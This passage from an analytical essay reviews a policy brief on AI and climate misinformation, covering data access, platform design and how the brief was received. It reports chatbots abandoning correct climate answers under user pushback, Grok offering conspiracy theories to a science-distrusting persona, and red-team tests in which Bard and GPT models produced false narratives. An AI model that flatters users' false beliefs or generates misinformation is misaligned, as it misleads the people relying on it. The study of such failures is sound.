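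The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook questions correctly, according to Heath's *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (2026), and climate scientists judged the models' longer explanations comparable to PhD-level work. Even the strongest models did worse when asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim, answering correctly only 71% to 77% of the time. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that models averaged 33.8%, about the score expected from guessing, when they had to work out whether two policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects.

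Accuracy also varied by language, averaging 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, and 78.3% in Swahili. Swahili speakers, whose region is especially vulnerable to climate change, would therefore get wrong answers almost twice as often as English speakers.

Researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then by claiming expertise and finally with made-up evidence. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Every model changed some of its answers, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

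The coverage makes this sound worse than it is. About eight in ten of the answers that changed, not of all answers, did so at the first objection. A fall of 31 to 35 points means that roughly a third of the correct answers changed, while the rest stayed the same even when challenged with invented evidence. Simple disagreement would then have been enough to change about a quarter of the correct answers, which is still a bad result for a source of scientific information.

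A user who raises such objections, for example by insisting that carbon dioxide is harmless, probably believes them already, so the model confirms a false belief rather than creating one. A curious person with no fixed view would mostly get the textbook answer. The harm is to doubters, who might otherwise have come across a correction.

Global Witness, a campaigning organisation, found a related problem in December 2025 in a test that involved no arguing. Its researchers posed as two users, one of whom appeared to distrust science, and compared the answers each received. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, offered climate conspiracy theories to the user who appeared to distrust science, according to The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025). Radio Free's *AI chatbots share climate conspiracies denial and disinformation* (2025) reports that ChatGPT also passed on misleading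 claims, but added a warning when it recommended climate sceptics or deniers. Meta AI recommended similar sources to both users, including climate activists and official bodies.

In effect, the software targets users without a campaigner directing it, because it adjusts to the views they reveal. A test with a couple of invented users can't establish how often this happens to real ones, but the contrast with Meta AI suggests that developers can avoid it. Grok's answers had drawn criticism before. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes the chatbot naming NASA as an authority on climate but mixing in sceptics' arguments about how urgent the problem is.

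Chatbots could also slow climate action without stating anything false. DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, describes a test with 28,800 prompts in which models were 7.5 times more likely to recommend continuing a current course of action than changing it, even when the current one was bad for the climate.

### AI that corrects false beliefs

Chatbots can also use the same abilities to counter climate falsehoods. If they persuade people through the information they give, a chatbot arguing for mainstream climate science has an advantage, because it has far more true facts to draw on.

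There is little direct evidence on climate. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had American adults use ChatGPT to check claims about climate change and rate how credible they found the claims and the answers. Participants' prior views and experience mattered most. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus, followed the issue or knew ChatGPT gave higher credibility ratings, as did younger people. When ChatGPT's answers cited authorities, participants' climate attitudes were slightly less extreme, but this is a correlation. The results don't show whether anyone gave up a false belief, but they suggest that the people most in need of correction may trust ChatGPT least.

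AI can also help fact-checkers find false claims, but Science News' *Spotting climate misinformation with AI requires expertly trained models* reports that general-purpose models need training guided by climate experts to do this well.

Distrust can make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most economists reject. It was less persuasive with participants who had first read a warning that its training data leaned towards the opposing party. Many American climate sceptics would need little prompting to suspect a chatbot of the same bias. Their suspicion would make them harder to correct, but it might also protect them from a chatbot that argued for a falsehood.

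## The brief's recommendations and its reception

Most of the evidence on persuasion and chatbots was published after the brief, and Galaz and colleagues use the closing chapter largely to call for evidence. They recommend better research methods, a joint response to overlapping disputes, and secure access to platform data. In her chapter on emotion, Metzler also proposes redesigning platforms.

### What the authors recommend

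The brief calls for new methods, drawn from several disciplines, for studying how recommender systems and other software affect the spread of misinformation, and how misinformation then affects opinions, behaviour and emotional well-being. This is hard to study because users and recommender systems influence each other. For example, a recommender system might show false posts about a wind farm to people who have complained about their electricity bills. Some of them click, the system learns from the clicks and shows them more, and a year later they oppose the wind farm. The posts may have changed their minds, or the system may have found people who were already inclined to oppose it, and a count of posts and clicks would look the same in both cases.

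The request for these studies is sensible but somewhat inconsistent with the introduction's call to act now. Until somebody does them, it is hard to say which change to a recommender system would help.

Galaz and colleagues also want researchers, policymakers and platforms to stop treating climate falsehoods separately from other misinformation. They believe misinformation is largely a symptom of deeper problems, which would mean that climate falsehoods tend to appear alongside others. Besides wind farms and diets, they mention conspiracy theories about geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) and false stories that blame forest fires on Islamic terrorism. A fact-checker who answers the forest-fire story with climate data may miss the point, because the people sharing it may care far more about immigration.

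The authors ask policymakers and platforms to respond proactively to these clusters, but don't describe what a response would look like. This is a serious omission because a cluster can include people who believe nothing false, such as someone who opposes a wind farm because of the noise. A platform that suppressed the whole cluster would silence that person along with someone who thinks the turbines use more electricity than they produce, and would probably make both more distrustful.

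Metzler suggests redesigning platforms, perhaps through their algorithms, to counter the way extreme voices crowd out moderate ones online. The redesign would make moderate majorities and the views that opposing groups share easier to see. In the wind farm dispute, a platform might rank a comment that both supporters and opponents liked above the angriest one. Metzler thinks such changes could reduce the spread of misinformation.

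The idea fits the finding that Americans badly underestimate each other's support for climate policy. But it may not do much for climate action, because Geiger and colleagues found that telling people the true level of agreement barely made them more willing to speak up. Platforms also earn money from engagement, and Metzler does not explain why a company would give up some of that income. She also argues that patiently explaining how scientists know the climate is changing builds trust.

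### Access to platform data

The most concrete recommendation concerns data access, and it is the only one for which Galaz and Daume name a law. In early 2023 Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the previous October, planned to charge researchers for data. Galaz and Daume had a direct stake in this, because their studies of the Australian bushfires and #yes2meat both relied on tweets. The brief warns that Botometer, a widely used tool for detecting bots, could become unavailable. TikTok's terms were also a problem, because they allowed the company to require researchers to delete data they had already analysed and to demand a copy of their work 30 days before publication.

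To show why access matters, the brief cites the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which independent researchers and journalists uncovered. The example is awkward because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, got its Facebook data from an academic whose app had collected it through Facebook's API. The case therefore also gives platforms a reason to hesitate before opening an API to anyone with a university post.

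In September 2024, Galaz said in DeSmog's *The ABCs of AI and Environmental Misinformation* that access to data had become more difficult on platforms like X, formerly Twitter, since Musk took over. He added that the world was changing faster than researchers could study it.

The authors hoped that the EU's Digital Services Act, due to apply in 2024, would help, and they urged other countries to follow. The act deals with the Cambridge Analytica problem by vetting researchers. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can ask a platform for data that is already public. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the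 data, but it can request changes to protect security or trade secrets. This second route opened on 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect, nearly two and a half years after the brief.

The Commission's first enforcement steps concerned public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made such data too hard for researchers to get. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access.

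Internal data matters more for the brief's argument. Researchers could use it to find out which users a recommender system had shown a false post, and how often. That would begin to fill the gap in the evidence on algorithms. But the research must concern risks within the EU, so a study of false claims about Australian bushfires might not qualify.

### What the brief asks of AI developers

The brief's recommendations are for researchers, policymakers and platforms. They demand little of AI companies, even though the brief has AI in its title, and none would require anyone to change a language model.

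DeSmog describes two tests from 2023 that had already shown problems for developers to fix. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning organisation, tried 100 false narratives on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Bard produced misinformation on 78 of them, including all ten about climate, and one answer included the advice to "relax and enjoy the ride". NewsGuard prompted two OpenAI models with 100 false narratives. GPT-3.5 produced 80% of them, and the newer GPT-4 produced all 100, in more detail and more convincingly. Both groups were trying to elicit falsehoods, so the results don't measure how often ordinary users received them, but NewsGuard's test does show that a more capable model was not automatically safer.

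The brief is partly defensible, because safeguards at Google or OpenAI do not stop a campaigner who runs a small model on a laptop, whereas a platform can limit a post regardless of who or what wrote it. But this defence does not apply to people who ask a chatbot a question in good faith. They get the answer without going through a social media platform, so the developer has to correct any errors. Outsiders would need the chatbot companies' records to find out how often chatbots give these people wrong answers, and the brief requests only social media data.

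Others have since proposed stricter measures. In March 2024, according to DeSmog, Climate Action Against Disinformation called for governments to set safety standards and to make companies and their chief executives liable for harm from generative AI. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend compulsory risk assessments before a company releases a model, and independent checks instead of self-reporting. Their main subject is environmental damage, but they count disinformation among its causes because it can weaken the political will for climate policy.

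### How others passed on the warning

The institutions behind the brief publicised it. A week before the Nobel Prize Summit, the Beijer Institute (2023) announced that Galaz would speak there about AI and climate misinformation. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's launch notice for the brief by Galaz and colleagues kept the "could" of the title, but said that AI-made texts, images and videos "basically cannot be distinguished" from human work. The brief itself makes clear that this was not yet true of video.

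The Stockholm Resilience Centre's web edition keeps the brief's "may very well" in the sentence about the perfect storm, but it also repeats, without a hedge, that ChatGPT's release "changed completely" the conditions for misinformation. The Climate Change Centre Austria, a research network, reprinted the start of the Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary and stopped one sentence after that claim, so its readers had to click through to see the hedged sentence about the perfect storm.

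*The web of deceit*, a 2024 article by the Swedish state-owned energy company Vattenfall, is inconsistent about AI's role in climate misinformation. It first states, without evidence, that generative AI "has played a pivotal role". A few paragraphs later, it accurately reports the centre's view that AI "has the potential" to create a perfect storm. Its examples are false claims that wind farms drive whales "crazy", which it attributes to Donald Trump, and that they cause plastic pollution, but it does not suggest that AI produced either. Vattenfall, which builds wind farms, could have used a better example from its own industry. DeSmog reports that in March 2023 the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, used AI to make a picture of a dead whale and wind turbines.

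DeSmog's own article is the most careful of these. It describes Galaz's work with Daume and Marklund on accessibility, sophistication and persuasion, but doesn't name the brief. Galaz told the site that AI "could be a major game changer" in the production of climate misinformation, though a heading in the article omits "could". His claim concerns only production. He argued that volume helps because it makes a message easier for someone else to pick up, but acknowledged that the evidence of any effect on climate opinion was still only experimental.

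Asheley Landrum, who studies science communication at Arizona State University, made the same distinction but was less worried. She told DeSmog that AI undoubtedly increases the quantity and amplification of misinformation, but that this may not change public opinion. The persuasion experiments published since then weaken her point a little, because they show that chatbots can change people's opinions when they pay attention. But they don't show that a larger number of posts changes opinions, which is what she doubted.

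Landrum also expected climate falsehoods to remain less common than other political falsehoods until an event such as a summit drew attention to the subject. The reported surge before COP30 fits her expectation, although the figures are too unclear to confirm it. She was more troubled that public figures can now dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. The brief omits this danger, which is real in climate politics. An oil executive caught on tape could claim that AI made the recording, and his supporters would have a reason to believe him.

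Galaz and Landrum disagreed less about the evidence than about how much to do before there is more of it. Galaz told DeSmog that "self-regulation has failed us" and called for regulation and for education by journalists and decision-makers. The psychologist John Cook preferred to press platforms not to fund misinformation or accept advertising from those who spread it. That would hurt a site that publishes AI-written articles for clicks, but not a committed campaigner who posts without pay.

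### Galaz's later work

Galaz developed his argument in the book *Dark Machines* (2025), which covers AI's energy use, discrimination and concentration of power as well as misinformation. In an episode of the Cities 1.5 podcast, also called *Dark Machines* and recorded around the time of the January 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, he said that generative AI was not yet having big effects on public opinion but was "clearly a growing risk". That August he said more firmly that it "is contributing" to the spread of false climate information. This is compatible with his earlier remark about public opinion, since false information can spread without changing what people believe.

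He was also more positive than the brief about AI as a remedy. He told Cities 1.5 that misinformation is never a purely technological problem, but that reducing it without AI would be "just impossible". Cook's team is trying to build an AI tool that, according to DeSmog, identifies a climate myth and the fallacy behind it, then writes a correction that begins and ends with the facts. Landrum doubted that such tools would reach people motivated to reject the correction.

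By 2025 Galaz had proposed measures aimed at AI companies, but they addressed the industry's ecological footprint rather than misinformation. He suggested a tax based on how much computing, water and carbon a company uses, with the proceeds going to AI projects that benefit people and the planet. When the Beijer Institute announced the book, he also called for legal and economic measures to make the industry track and cut its footprint. Such a tax might reduce emissions, but it would hardly deter anyone from spreading falsehoods, because a model needs so little computing to write a short post. For misinformation, he mentioned filtering and better recommender systems, which are mainly jobs for platforms.

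Other researchers make a similar argument, though they may not have taken it from the brief. Schön and colleagues argue that falsehoods are easy to produce, that engagement-driven feeds and bots spread them, and that this leads to distrust of science. They cite other sources for this, although elsewhere they rely heavily on a 2021 paper by Galaz and colleagues about AI and sustainability. A shop's search page can also spread doubt without bots or generative AI. Schön and colleagues give the example of an Amazon search for books on climate change, which for several months kept offering as an editors' pick a book widely described as promoting denial.

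Galaz himself cited the brief in a much more hopeful report. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius et al., 2025) uses a review of more than 8,500 publications to examine how AI could help sustainability research. The chapter on science communication, which Galaz wrote with Masahiro Ryo and Andrew Merrie, cites the brief as its first reference, for the warning that generative AI "may very well" amplify climate misinformation. This wording is no firmer than the brief's was two and a half years earlier, but the chapter adds a new danger, chatbots that distort scientific facts.

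The chapter then covers the benefits of language models, which can put research into plain words, use the UN climate panel's reports to answer questions, and adapt to each reader's knowledge, language and preferences. In 2023 Galaz feared that this kind of adaptation could be used to tailor falsehoods. The two views are consistent, since honest and dishonest writers can use the same tool. But if tailoring adds as little to persuasion as the experiments suggest, both the fear and the hope are somewhat exaggerated. That doubt doesn't apply to making a flood warning available in a language people understand, which is probably the stronger case for the technology.

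The report is harder to reconcile with the book. In *Dark Machines*, Galaz calls it naive and dangerous to assume that AI and the climate crisis will evolve together for everyone's benefit. In the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Responsible AI can help science tackle the planetary crises*, he says that AI holds "vast potential to advance science for action", provided that people use it responsibly. The two differ partly because the book is about the industry's incentives and the report is about research methods.

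Google DeepMind paid for the report's workshop, travel, research assistance and layout, and two of its employees are among the co-authors. Galaz also receives support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Galaz and colleagues declare all of this, and they discuss AI's energy use, biases and invented citations at some length. Their chapter on communication also recommends NotebookLM, a Google product, for turning scientific documents into podcasts.
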